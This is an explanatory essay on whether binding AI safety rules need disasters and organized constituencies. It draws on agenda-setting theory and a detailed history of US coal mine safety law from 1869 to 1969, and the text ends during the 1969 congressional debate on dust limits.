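# Do AI safety rules require disasters and organized constituencies to emerge?

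## Focusing events, organized constituencies and binding rules

AI safety rules are requirements that governments place on companies that build or use artificial intelligence, in order to prevent serious harm. A rule might require a company to test a model before release, report accidents, or keep the ability to shut a system down. Companies have promised some of these things voluntarily, but a binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders, so it still applies when compliance becomes expensive.

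Many people expect binding rules to follow disasters. The usual example is the US Coal Act of 1969, which Congress passed only after an explosion had killed 78 miners and tens of thousands of others had gone on strike. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin say scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They trace the idea to mid-twentieth-century writers and describe it as a rival to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation they want. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, has a similar expectation for AI and thinks governments probably won't break their deadlock on global AI governance until there is a significant disruption.

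The coal story runs several claims together, and different evidence bears on each of them:

- A disaster is necessary. No binding safety rule appears without one, so a single rule that lawmakers passed before any disaster would refute the claim.
- A disaster is sufficient. Enough deaths will bring a rule whoever is or isn't organized, so a mass-casualty event that led to no rule would refute it.
- An organized constituency is necessary. This means a group that shares a stake in a rule and has the members, money or leverage to press for it over time. A rule that passed with no such group behind it would count against the claim.
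- The two work only together. Neither a disaster nor a constituency is enough alone, but the pair is. This is the most demanding claim, since it contains both of the necessity claims and adds a prediction of its own, that a rule will follow whenever both are present.

Few generalizations about politics hold without exception, and a single exception would disprove the claim that disasters are necessary for rules. Disasters might still make rules much more likely, bring them sooner, or make them stronger. These weaker claims deserve the most attention, but they are harder to test.

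### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the standard account of why governments act on a problem at one moment and ignore it at another. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that three streams of activity run through government more or less independently of one another.

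The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials have come to see as needing action. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways a condition gets that status: indicators, such as a rising death rate; feedback from existing programs; and focusing events, a term Kingdon coined for crises and disasters that call attention to a problem. Kingdon thought indicators and feedback often needed "a little push" from such an event.

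The policy stream consists of proposals that civil servants, academics and interest groups draft, exchange and revise for years, usually out of public view. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) describes how specialists sort this "primeval soup" of ideas by whether each proposal is technically feasible, affordable and consistent with the values of the people who must approve it. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organized interests, and the party makeup of the government.

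A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics coincide, making large change possible. Someone has to join the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are legislators, officials or advocates who have spent years on a proposal and attach it to whatever problem has just caught the public's attention. The proposal has to exist already because a legislature that starts drafting after a disaster may still be drafting when attention has moved elsewhere. Much of the airport security policy Congress adopted after September 11, 2001 had circulated in Washington since earlier bombings and crashes.

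Kingdon's theory doesn't require a disaster for reform to happen, though people often cite it for that view. An election or the scheduled expiry of a program can also open a policy window. Kingdon didn't think a disaster was enough, either. In his interviews, focusing events seldom put a subject on the agenda by themselves; they mostly reinforced a worry officials already had or added to a series of similar events.

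Schiff applied the framework to AI by coding 63 strategy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. The events and statistics in them were overwhelmingly about economic growth and competition with other countries, and very little covered events that showed social or ethical harm. General statements about ethics often came without specific proposals. The documents predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about the present agenda. They still show that a government can turn its attention to a technology, and produce a good deal of policy about it, without a safety disaster prompting it to.

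### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to include powerful symbols and even policymakers' personal experiences. Carpenter and Sin's examples of critical events in the regulation literature are just as varied: a novel about meatpacking, a report on car safety, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused over several years. With a list that broad, a historian can find an event before almost any statute.

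Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, narrowed the term "focusing event" in 1997 so that researchers could measure such events. His definition has five parts, each of which excludes some events.

A focusing event is sudden. Earthquakes strike without warning, and hurricanes with a few days' notice. Suddenness matters because opponents of change have no time to prepare, and the public and officials become alarmed at the same time.

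Focusing events are relatively rare. Road crashes, by contrast, kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, a few at a time, and a single crash hardly ever changes the law.

A focusing event is harmful or reveals the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can qualify. This matters for AI because much of the argument concerns "warning shots", events short of catastrophe that show the danger clearly enough to change minds.

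The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", such as the residents of one valley or the patients who took one drug. People who can identify each other as victims organize more easily.

Policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at almost the same time. If officials or companies know first, they can prepare an explanation or keep the matter quiet.

Birkland also put the word "potential" in front of the term, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

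DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues tested COVID-19 against this definition. The pandemic was harmful and rare, but it was not sudden, since American officials had weeks of notice. It was also not confined to one place, and health officials knew of the outbreak at least a week before the general public did. COVID-19 was therefore not a classic focusing event, yet it dominated both Congress and the *New York Times*, and Congress enacted eleven laws in response between March and August 2020. Those laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened the terms of existing programs. None was designed to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues were writing little more than a year after the outbreak began, which is early to expect preventive laws, so the case is better evidence about attention than about lawmaking in the long run. It does show that a slow event can open a policy window, and that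 a burst of legislation may contain no new safety duty.

An event can also fit the definition of a focusing event and change little. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which repeatedly draw attention. But the issue is so divisive that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, and the law often stays the same.

### Birkland's comparison of four hazards

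In a 1998 article, "Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting", Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find what besides severity predicts what follows a disaster. He relied mainly on testimony before US congressional committees, examining who testified, what they discussed, and whether they wanted policy to change. He used this to judge whether an event changed the dominant topic in its field, whether it brought new groups into the debate, and whether groups tried to widen the issue or contain it.

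He found that events could do all of these things, but to very different degrees, and that much of the difference came from how the people concerned with each hazard had organized. Oil spills set environmental groups against an industry. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the spill gave those groups someone to blame and a cause to campaign for. It also ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Nuclear power also had organized supporters and opponents, but they were already arguing when an accident happened, and they fought over what it meant.

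Earthquakes had a smaller community of seismologists and engineers, and hurricanes had no real equivalent. According to Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, witnesses at congressional hearings about a particular earthquake mostly discussed disaster relief. When an earthquake hearing concerned no particular event, they mostly discussed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which is a federal research and prevention program. At hurricane hearings, witnesses talked about relief in both situations. So disasters pulled the discussion toward relief, and experts kept prevention under discussion in the quiet years.

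This is the best evidence in the focusing-event literature that organization matters, but Birkland measured attention and argument in Congress, which come well before a binding rule. He also studied only four hazards, so it is hard to separate the effect of a community's organization from the effect of the type of event. A hurricane has no owner to sue or regulate, so oil spills might produce stronger laws than hurricanes even if the two communities were equally well organized.

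### Policies without publics

In *Reconsidering Policy Design*, the political scientist Peter May (1991) places policies on a continuum from those "with publics", where organized groups follow the issue and fight over it, to those "without publics", where hardly anyone outside a circle of specialists has organized around it. Hurricane policy is an example of the second kind. Millions of people may be at risk, but they don't act as a group.

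Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) applies the idea to natural hazards in the United States. No social movement forms around the threat of earthquakes or floods. After a disaster, residents and local officials want to rebuild. Building more safely is cheapest at that point, but that is also when interest in it fades. Between 1988 and mid-1996, federal spending on the main program for reducing future damage was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. Poor value does not explain the low spending, since Birkland cites a 2005 estimate that each dollar spent on reducing damage yields four dollars in benefits.

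A program can lose its funding when no organized public defends it. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency began Project Impact, a small program that helped towns prepare for disasters. In 2001 an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, and supporters credited the project with limiting damage in nearby Seattle. The Bush administration ended it the same year. Some members of Congress tried to restore $25 million in funding but failed. Birkland thinks the project was easy to end because the executive branch had started it without a mandate from Congress and because few local champions defended it.

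Still, policies without publics do produce laws. Congress created the earthquake program in 1977, six years after a destructive earthquake in the San Fernando Valley of California, largely on the advice of experts. But such laws tend to be weak. They pay for research or attach planning conditions to grants, and seldom order anyone to do anything under threat of penalty. May also writes in *Policy Design and Implementation Perspectives* that the politics surrounding past catastrophes sets the government's agenda for such risks, when an assessment of the full range of risks should. This puts a hazard that has not yet produced a catastrophe at a disadvantage, particularly if only specialists worry about it.

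### Why the people who would benefit seldom organize

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to organize for something that would benefit all their members. A safety rule protects everyone in a group whether or not they helped to win it. Suppose the rule is worth *V* to the whole group, one member gets a fraction *F* of that benefit, and a campaign to win the rule costs *C*. That member will pay for the campaign alone only if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. In a large group *F* is tiny, so it makes sense for each person to leave the campaign to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody campaigns.

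A hypothetical rule might be worth $1 billion to 100 million people, or $10 each, and cost five companies $100 million apiece. None of those people would spend $5 million to secure $10, but any one of the companies would spend that much to stop the rule. All the organized money would go toward opposing the rule, even though its benefits are twice its costs.

Olson thought large groups overcame free riding mainly by offering members benefits that outsiders could not get, or by making membership compulsory. Unions offered insurance and help in disputes, and negotiated contracts that required every worker to join. But his theory predicts less collective action than actually occurs. Millions of people have since joined environmental groups that give them only a magazine, apparently because they care about the cause.

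In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Most safety rules benefit the public broadly and put the cost on one industry. Wilson called the politics of such rules "entrepreneurial politics", because they pass only when a skilled advocate rouses an otherwise passive public, often with the help of a scandal or a crisis. His model was Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s.

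Wilson holds that a disaster and a good advocate can substitute for an organized constituency, whereas Birkland holds that a disaster has the most effect where a constituency already exists to use it. If Wilson is right, the claim that disasters and organized constituencies work only together is false. Rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them, seem to clearly fit the type Wilson describes, because a handful of companies would bear the direct cost and nearly everyone would benefit. On his account, a disaster would matter more for these rules than it did for miners, who had a union.

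Constituencies also differ in what they can do once they have organized. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished workers' associational power, which comes from belonging to unions, parties or other organizations, from their structural power, which comes from the fact that production stops when they stop working. Coal miners at their strongest had both. A dock crew without a union may have structural power but no reliable way to coordinate its use. An association of bereaved parents has members, votes and public sympathy, but it cannot halt anyone's business. Public sympathy fades as attention does, while a strike costs the employer money every day until it is settled.

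### Events that earn the label afterwards

Critics of focusing-event theory object that scholars tend to identify the focusing event after they know the outcome. When a law passes, they look back for a disaster that could explain it. Disasters that changed nothing are left out, so the theory appears to succeed every time. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, reviewed 428 studies of crises and policy. They describe change after a crisis as "neither uniform nor inevitable" and complain that scholars rely on after-the-fact interpretation because the field lacks a firm account of how crises lead to policy change.

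The objection does more damage to the claim that disasters are sufficient for laws than to the claim that they are necessary. It is reasonable to test necessity by starting from laws and looking back for a disaster, but a collection of successful laws can't show whether disasters are sufficient. That test has to start from disasters, including those that led to a weak law or none, and trace what followed. The disasters should be chosen by the harm they did, regardless of what came next. Birkland's definition of a "potential" focusing event makes this possible, because an event can meet it on the day it happens.

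Some problems remain even after the failures are added. In an industry that suffers a disaster every year or two, every law will come soon after one, whether or not the disaster had anything to do with it. Anyone applying the backward test therefore also needs to know whether the law was already advancing before the disaster. "Organized constituency" can be used as loosely as "focusing event". Every law has some supporters, and if any cluster of them counts as a constituency, then a constituency is necessary only in the trivial sense that somebody must want the law. The term has to mean a group that could keep up the pressure after the news coverage ended.

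### Five questions for every case

Mine explosions, nuclear accidents and lawsuits over chatbots have little in common on the surface. Putting the same five questions to each makes them comparable:

1. What happened, and how many people were harmed? The answer may be that nothing had happened yet.
2. Who was organized, and did they have structural power, associational power or neither?
3. What proposal was ready before the event?
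4. What binding rule followed? Relief money, inquiries and voluntary promises don't count.
5. How fast did it follow?

The American drug law of 1938 shows how a disaster, organized supporters and a ready proposal can together lead to a binding rule. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. Paul Wax, in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), puts the deaths at 105 and notes that no rule had required toxicity testing before sale. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, reports that mothers of dead children wrote to President Roosevelt and that women's organizations rallied behind the strongest possible bill. The mothers and these organizations had associational power but no structural power. A proposal was already available, because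 Congress had been holding hearings on a replacement for the 1906 drug law since 1933. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before putting it on the market.

A disaster, a constituency and a finished proposal were all present, and a strong rule came quickly, as we would expect if disasters and constituencies work together. It is less clear that the deaths were necessary. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article for the Food and Drug Administration's magazine, that by 1937 the parties had settled most of their arguments, although the bill had stalled, and that the poisonings "hastened" its enactment. Some law might have passed a few years later without them, perhaps with weaker provisions on new drugs.

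## Coal mine disasters and weak laws in the United States, 1869 to 1952

American coal miners suffered many mass-casualty disasters, and at times had a strong union, long before they had much federal protection. Until 1952, no federal law covering mines in the states let an inspector order an owner to do anything. The table shows the main disasters and the law that followed each. Its federal entries follow *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the present federal regulator.

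| Disaster | Deaths | Law that followed | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avondale, Pennsylvania, September 1869 | 110 | State anthracite mining law, 1870 | Ask a court to stop work at a mine |
| Monongah, West Virginia, December 1907 | 362 | Act creating the Bureau of Mines, 1910 | Nothing; the Bureau could only do research |
| Six explosions in 1940 | 277 | Federal inspection act, May 1941 | Enter mines and publish recommendations |
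| Centralia, Illinois, March 1947 | 111 | Joint resolution of Congress, August 1947 | Report violations of federal standards, for one year |
| West Frankfort, Illinois, December 1951 | 119 | Federal Coal Mine Safety Act, July 1952 | Close all or part of a mine in certain dangers |

### Avondale and the Pennsylvania laws

On September 6, 1869, a fire blocked the only exit shaft of the Avondale colliery, an anthracite (hard coal) mine in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. According to Explore PA History, 108 men and boys suffocated, and two rescuers also died.

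Pennsylvania had passed a mine safety law in April 1869, five months before the Avondale fire. Earth Magazine's *Pennsylvania's Avondale coal mine fire kills 110, igniting reform* partly credits the law to lobbying by the Workingmen's Benevolent Association, a miners' union founded the year before. According to Harold Aurand's history of the anthracite unions, *From the Molly Maguires to the United Mine Workers*, the law required owners to ventilate their mines and have a "mine boss" check them every morning, and it let a state inspector enter at any reasonable time. But it applied only to Schuylkill County. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2016) reports that a local politician had asked for Luzerne County to be exempted.

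So a binding rule came before the famous disaster, in a place where the union was organized. This counts against the idea that legislators act only after a mass death, although the rule still followed harm, since mining was already killing people steadily.

After the fire, the union sent a committee with a member from each county to the state capital, and the legislature passed a law for every anthracite mine in the state. The 1870 law gave owners four months to provide a second exit and created six inspectors, who could ask a court to stop work at a mine that didn't comply. It also barred boys under 12 from working underground and required heated washrooms. These last two provisions had nothing to do with the fire, so the union evidently used the public's alarm to win other things it wanted.

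Enforcement was poor. In 1872 a Luzerne County court refused to close a mine with a single exit because the law mentioned only shafts and slopes, and miners entered this mine by a tunnel. One inspector waited a year and a half for a hearing. Explore PA History's *Labor Strikes and Mine Disasters* calls the law "widely ignored", though Aurand found that inspectors praised the large companies and complained mostly about small independent ones.

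Later changes to the law tracked the union's strength more closely than they tracked disasters. While the union was declining, miners won only two minor amendments in six years. Organizing revived after the strikes of 1877, and legislators became more receptive. In 1885 they adopted a much stricter code drafted by a commission of inspectors, miners and owners, but the accident rate kept rising.

Other coal states passed their first mining laws between 1872 and 1912. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, found that states with more miners' union chapters in 1880 tended to act earlier (the correlation between the number of chapters and the year of adoption was −0.55). States with larger coal industries also acted earlier, so this correlation alone can't show that unions were the cause. Fishback also concluded that large coal companies worked to narrow the rules, weaken their enforcement,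 and direct them more at workers than at managers.

### A Bureau of Mines that could not inspect mines

The explosion at Monongah in 1907 killed 362 miners. Bell (2010), in *10 Things You Didn't Know About Mining Law*, calls it the worst mining accident in American history and reports more than 3,000 mining deaths that year, also a record. A proposal for a federal mining bureau dated from 1865, but Congress did not create one until 1910, after Monongah and several other disasters.

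The new Bureau of Mines could investigate accidents and study safer methods, but the act expressly denied its staff any right to inspect or supervise a mine, so the deadliest mining disaster in American history led to no binding federal rule. *Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* (1969), a later report by the House Committee on Education and Labor, calls the omission of inspection and supervision powers "glaring but deliberate".

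Forbes (1954) writes in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* that the Bureau's engineers soon learned what caused explosions and how to prevent them. One method was rock dusting, which means spreading powdered limestone through a mine so that coal dust on the floor and walls can't carry a flame. The Bureau passed its findings to the industry, but owners were free to ignore them. Nearly 82,000 coal miners died in accidents between 1901 and 1940, according to *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*, a 1942 Russell Sage Foundation study by former miner Edward Wieck.

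### The inspection act of 1941

Six explosions killed 277 miners in 1940, the highest annual death toll from major mine disasters since 1928. The following May, Congress passed an inspection bill that had been pending for two years. Federal inspectors could now enter any coal mine and publish their findings, but they couldn't make owners fix the hazards they found.

It is hard to say how much the 1940 explosions contributed. Every year from 1931 to 1940 had at least one accident that killed five or more miners, so the timing alone proves little. Still, the explosions probably got a stalled bill moving. The Russell Sage study reports that miners had done the most to promote such measures and that mine managers had often opposed them.

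The 1941 act may have saved lives even though it was not binding. John O'Leary, a later director of the Bureau, told Congress that coal mining deaths averaged 1.5 per million hours worked in the ten years to 1941 and 1.2 in the ten years after, though he added that the improvement stopped in 1947. Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, analyzed fatality rates over time and also found a significant reduction from the law. It may have worked because owners disliked having federal inspectors publish their failings, or because state inspectors became more careful.

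### Centralia

The United Mine Workers of America, the main national miners' union, wanted more than inspections. Its president, John L. Lewis, had campaigned since the 1930s to make the federal government responsible for mine safety (McDaniel 2016). In 1946 the government took over the soft-coal mines during a strike, and Interior Secretary Julius Krug became their administrator. That July the Bureau of Mines issued a detailed Federal Mine Safety Code after consulting management and labor.

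The Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois was operating under this code when it exploded on March 25, 1947, killing 111 men. The Mine Safety Training Repository reproduces a finding that the mine's dust and blasting practices violated both the code and state law. State officials had ample warning. The Illinois Times recounts that Driscoll Scanlan, a state inspector, had repeatedly urged rock dusting, and that about a year before the explosion miners had written to the governor asking him to "please save our lives".

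Lewis told a Senate committee that Krug's "criminal negligence" had murdered the men. He said that only two of the 3,345 mines the government inspected in 1946 fully met the code. The union called its members out for six days of mourning, according to *Centralia Mine Disaster* (2009). In testimony reproduced in Past Daily's *John L. Lewis*, Lewis told Congress that Krug had now closed 518 mines as unsafe. He also said that the union had stopped work for 17 days the previous autumn to try to negotiate better safety terms, until an injunction and fines forced the men back.

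In August, Congress adopted the first federal safety standards for soft-coal mines in the states. Inspectors could do no more than notify the owner and the state of a violation. The standards expired after a year.

Centralia is strong evidence that a disaster and an organized constituency are not enough together to produce a binding rule. The disaster killed 111 people, the miners had a national union that could stop coal production, and a code was already written. But the miners lacked a favorable Congress. That June, Congress had passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions, over President Truman's veto. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream was missing. The miners' structural power was also limited, because a court could order them back to work.

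### The operators' arguments

Mine operators and their allies made much the same case against federal enforcement for decades. The Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Quotes* collects examples chosen to show how industries resist regulation. Some concern the powers of the states. In 1940 John Battle of the National Coal Association, the operators' trade group, told a House committee that federal policing of mines was wrong in principle and probably unconstitutional. West Virginia's governor called it a threat to state sovereignty. In 1952 Representative Thomas Werdel of California compared the proposed inspectors to the police of Germany and Russia.

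Operators also argued that law couldn't fix careless behavior. In 1908 the *Coal Trade Bulletin* blamed "the perversity of human nature," and in 1947 the National Coal Association's lawyer told senators that most accidents came from carelessness, which only education could correct.

Miners sometimes took risks, but working arrangements could encourage them to. In the Pennsylvania anthracite mines that Aurand describes, miners had to fetch timber to hold up the roof from a pile on the surface, and few wanted to lose working time going up for another prop. State inspectors proposed paying extra for this work or having the timber delivered, and in 1883 the legislature required owners to supply props on request. Such a rule could reduce accidents that seemed to be caused by miners' carelessness.

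James Hyslop, president of the Hanna Coal Company, distinguished between ordinary mining accidents and disasters, a distinction that proved important in 1952. He said that ordinary accidents caused about 90 percent of mining deaths and that the individual miner usually played an important role in them. Disasters caused the other 10 percent and, according to him, were preventable and almost never the fault of an individual workman. An explosion at one of Hanna's mines had killed 73 men in 1940. Hyslop thus conceded that disasters needed attention, but he still held individual miners largely responsible for ordinary accidents.

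### West Frankfort and the 1952 act

On December 21, 1951, an explosion killed 119 men at the Orient No. 2 mine in West Frankfort, Illinois. A month later, President Truman urged Congress to pass pending bills that would let the Interior Department enforce safety standards. He signed the *Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* (1952) on July 16, less than seven months after the explosion.

The act required an inspection of each covered underground mine at least once a year. If an inspector found that an explosion, a fire, a flood or an accident to the cars or hoists that carried miners was about to happen, the inspector had to order everyone out of the danger area at once, except those needed to remove the danger. This power to close a mine for "imminent danger" could apply to one tunnel or the whole mine.

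The act also set standards for matters such as ventilation, coal dust and electrical equipment. When an owner broke a standard without creating an imminent danger, the inspector set a deadline to fix the problem and could close the area if the owner missed it. In states that had joined the federal inspection plan, a closure order of this kind also needed the agreement of a state inspector or a court-appointed engineer. Madison McCulloch, a lawyer for the Interior Department, wrote in *Enforcement of Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Regulations* that the Bureau rarely used this power and that any effort to fix the problem usually protected an owner from closure.

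An owner who willfully defied a closure order faced a fine of up to $2,000, but breaking a safety standard carried no fine. Owners could appeal an order to the Bureau's director, a review board and then the federal courts. Miners could not appeal when an inspector left a mine open, though one of the review board's three members had to represent the miners' point of view.

Congress exempted from the 1952 law every strip mine and every mine that regularly employed 14 or fewer people underground. The Bureau could still inspect the small underground mines under the 1941 law, but owners didn't have to follow its advice. Owners of gassy mines could also keep using electrical equipment that failed the new standard if they already owned it or had ordered it. Truman's signing statement listed these exemptions among the law's defects. He had been told that Congress allowed the equipment exemption to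 spare the industry any cost, and he warned that dangerous conditions could continue for years as a result.

### Disaster deaths and everyday deaths

The act's stated purpose was "the prevention of major disasters in coal mines". The Bureau of Mines counted an accident as a major disaster if it killed five or more people. But most miners killed at work died alone or in twos and threes, when part of a roof fell or a coal car struck them. Truman pointed out that the five types of disaster the act addressed had caused only about 7 percent of coal mining deaths in the previous twenty years. He said he was listing the law's defects so that the public would not mistake it for a general accident-prevention measure.

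The rules on roofs show how narrow the law was. Owners had to support the roof over roadways and travelways, but the act set no equivalent duty at the working face, where miners cut the coal. A roof about to fall on one miner did not justify an imminent-danger order.

A disaster can therefore affect what a law covers as well as whether it passes. After an explosion, legislators have a specific failure to prevent, and opponents can accept rules against that failure while resisting all others. The limits of the 1952 act closely match Hyslop's distinction between disasters and ordinary accidents, though this doesn't prove that they came from his testimony. The 1870 law went further beyond the disaster that prompted it than the 1952 act did, so a law doesn't have to be limited to the kind of event that led to it.

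The union won some wider protection through its 1952 wage agreement and later ones, which incorporated the federal safety code, according to the Bureau of Mines circular *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61*. But federal inspectors could not enforce the code. O'Leary told Congress in 1969 that mines complied almost completely with the act's mandatory rules, whereas large mines followed about 65 percent of the code's voluntary provisions. Among small mines, the figure was 33 percent in one state and 7 percent in another. O'Leary was asking for more power at the time, and the mandatory rules may have been easier to meet, but the gap is large enough to suggest that enforcement mattered.

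Interior Secretary Walter Hickel told the same Congress that the death rate from major disasters had fallen by about half since 1952, while the overall death rate had not improved since 1947. These figures are consistent, because major disasters caused only 7 percent of deaths, and halving them would cut the total by only 3 or 4 percent. *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson 1976), a dissertation skeptical of safety regulation in general, found that the 1952 act had no effect on injuries. Even the fall in disaster deaths is uncertain evidence that the act worked, since the yearly number varied widely, from 7 in 1933 to 277 in 1940. Congress extended the act to small underground mines in 1966 but left most everyday dangers to the states until it passed a much stronger law in 1969.

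## The Farmington explosion, the black lung strike and the Coal Act of 1969

The 1969 law began as a bill that President Lyndon Johnson sent to Congress on September 11, 1968, ten weeks before the Farmington explosion, which usually gets credit for the law. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1968), Johnson wrote that more than 5,500 miners had died on the job since the 1952 act, and that more than 80 percent of the country's underground coal mines had broken at least one federal safety standard in the past year. Nearly half of fatal accidents happened at the working face, where inspectors still had little authority. Johnson's bill would have extended federal enforcement to the face and to surface mines, added penalties, and required health standards for coal dust.

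The dust provision targeted coal workers' pneumoconiosis, or black lung, which is lung damage caused by years of inhaling coal dust. Britain began compensating miners for it in 1943, when most American doctors still called it "miner's asthma" and considered it a normal result of the work. The US Public Health Service didn't receive money for a large study until 1963. The study found signs of the disease on the X-rays of 1 in 10 working miners and 1 in 5 former miners in Appalachia, according to the Surgeon General's testimony, which the House Committee on Education and Labor reprinted.

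By September 1968 the government had alarming statistics and a finished proposal, which President Johnson supported. He admitted that it was late in the session, and Congress adjourned without passing the bill.

### November 1968: the explosion

Consolidation Coal's No. 9 mine near Farmington, West Virginia, exploded at about 5:30 a.m. on November 20. Of the 99 men underground, 21 escaped. Fires burned for more than a week, and on November 30 workers sealed the mine with 78 men still inside. An explosion at the same mine had killed 16 men in 1954.

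Americans followed the disaster on television, as West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* recounts. According to *Black Lung Movement* in e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia, viewers heard public officials and Tony Boyle, the president of the United Mine Workers, defend the company. Some of the speakers suggested that disasters were an accepted risk of mining. Ken Hechler, a West Virginia congressman, paid for the Farmington widows and hundreds of miners to travel to Washington.

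The outgoing administration used the attention to push its existing plans. In December the Interior Department held a national conference on mine safety, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare recommended a dust limit of 3.0 milligrams per cubic meter of air.

### The Black Lung Association

A few union activists in southern West Virginia had started holding meetings about black lung that autumn, before the explosion. Barbara Ellen Smith, who took part in the movement, collected their memories for Southern Exposure (1984). Joe Malay, an early leader, recalled writing to about 20 union locals and getting one to come. Perhaps a dozen people attended the first meeting. Miners feared that the company would fire them and that the union would retaliate. Smith writes that the Farmington explosion converted many others to the cause overnight.

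West Virginia's workers' compensation system did not recognize black lung as an occupational disease, and the miners wanted it to pay people the disease had disabled. Delegates to the union's national conventions had been asking their leaders to take up the issue since 1942. The leaders ignored or sidetracked them until 1968, when Boyle agreed to support a campaign, but only at the state level.

In December 1968 a small group of miners formed the Black Lung Association. Its first president, Charles Brooks, put up his house to raise money for a lawyer who would draft a compensation bill, and union locals gave between $100 and $1,000 each. Three physicians, I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, spoke at rallies across the coalfields. They brought lungs from a miner who had died of black lung, and Buff shouted at the audience to feel them.

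The founders were all male union members, but retired miners, wives and widows joined as the meetings grew. Mildred Mullins, the wife of one founder, remembered old men at the rallies who struggled to breathe and wept as they described living without a pension. Lawyers, Guns & Money gives more credit to young miners who had come back from Vietnam or from Midwestern cities where they had seen civil rights protests. The campaign needed disabled miners to show what the disease did and working miners to stop production.

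Mine operators denied that coal dust caused miners' lung disease and blamed smoking and pollution. They also said it was unconstitutional to compensate people who were already disabled. Union district officials called the activists communists and accused them of tearing the union apart. The association's leaders avoided attacking Boyle in public, which let him discredit himself by opposing a popular cause.

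### February and March 1969: the strike

By mid-February the association's bill was stuck in a state legislative committee. Malay recalled that miners could hardly work all day and then drive to Charleston, the capital, to lobby, while the operators' lobbyists practically lived there.

On February 18, miners at the East Gulf mine, which employed 282 men, walked out. The next day the Beckley Post-Herald (1969) reported that at least nine mines were affected. A spokesman told the paper that the East Gulf men were supporting the black lung bill, but Malay thought the first strikers had walked out over another grievance and cited black lung partly to avoid being fired. Within three days, 10,000 miners were on strike. The wildcat strike, which the union had not authorized, spread because activists drove to mines in other counties and explained the cause to miners they met, who then brought out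 their own workmates.

On February 26, about 2,000 miners marched to the capitol. Governor Arch Moore offered to introduce a new bill at a special session, but the miners ignored him and went inside to lobby. When the committee produced a weak bill, the rest of the state's miners stopped work, bringing the number on strike to more than 40,000. The Zinn Education Project's *Beginning of Wildcat “Black Lung” Strikes* estimates 45,000 and adds that miners in Ohio and Pennsylvania struck in sympathy. The legislature passed a stronger bill in early March, and the miners stayed out to make sure the governor signed it.

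The new law made black lung compensable, with maximum benefits of about $45 to $50 a week, according to *Black Lung Revolt in West Virginia*, an article in *Dissent*. Many participants were disappointed. One legislator said a compromise had "cut the heart out" of the bill, and activists privately thought it nearly worthless. The law also did nothing to reduce dust. Still, miners had won a binding rule about a disease that kills slowly, with no single event to dramatize it, despite opposition from their employers and much of their own union. They had great structural power, since the strike shut down the state's coal industry. The Black Lung Association and sympathetic locals provided the organization that Boyle would not. But the strike came only three months after Farmington, so it doesn't show what the movement could have achieved without the explosion.

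### The bills in Congress

President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and in March proposed a bill much like Johnson's. His Interior Secretary, Walter Hickel, told a House subcommittee that the everyday record of death and disease was reason enough to act. Hickel also warned that coal companies were having trouble recruiting young men, which threatened the country's energy supply.

The subcommittee visited Britain in May to learn how to set a dust limit. British researchers had estimated that a miner who worked for 35 years in air averaging 3.0 milligrams of dust per cubic meter had about a 5 percent chance of developing any black lung and about a 2 percent chance of developing a more advanced stage. Below about 2.2 milligrams, the chance of the advanced stage was practically zero. The Bureau of Mines had sampled the air in 29 large American mines. In 21 of them, it measured the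 exposure of workers operating continuous mining machines, which cut and load coal without blasting, and in 13 of those 21 the average was above 5.5 milligrams. But mechanics and many other workers were already exposed to less than 3.0 milligrams, so the committee concluded that the industry could reach that level within a year.

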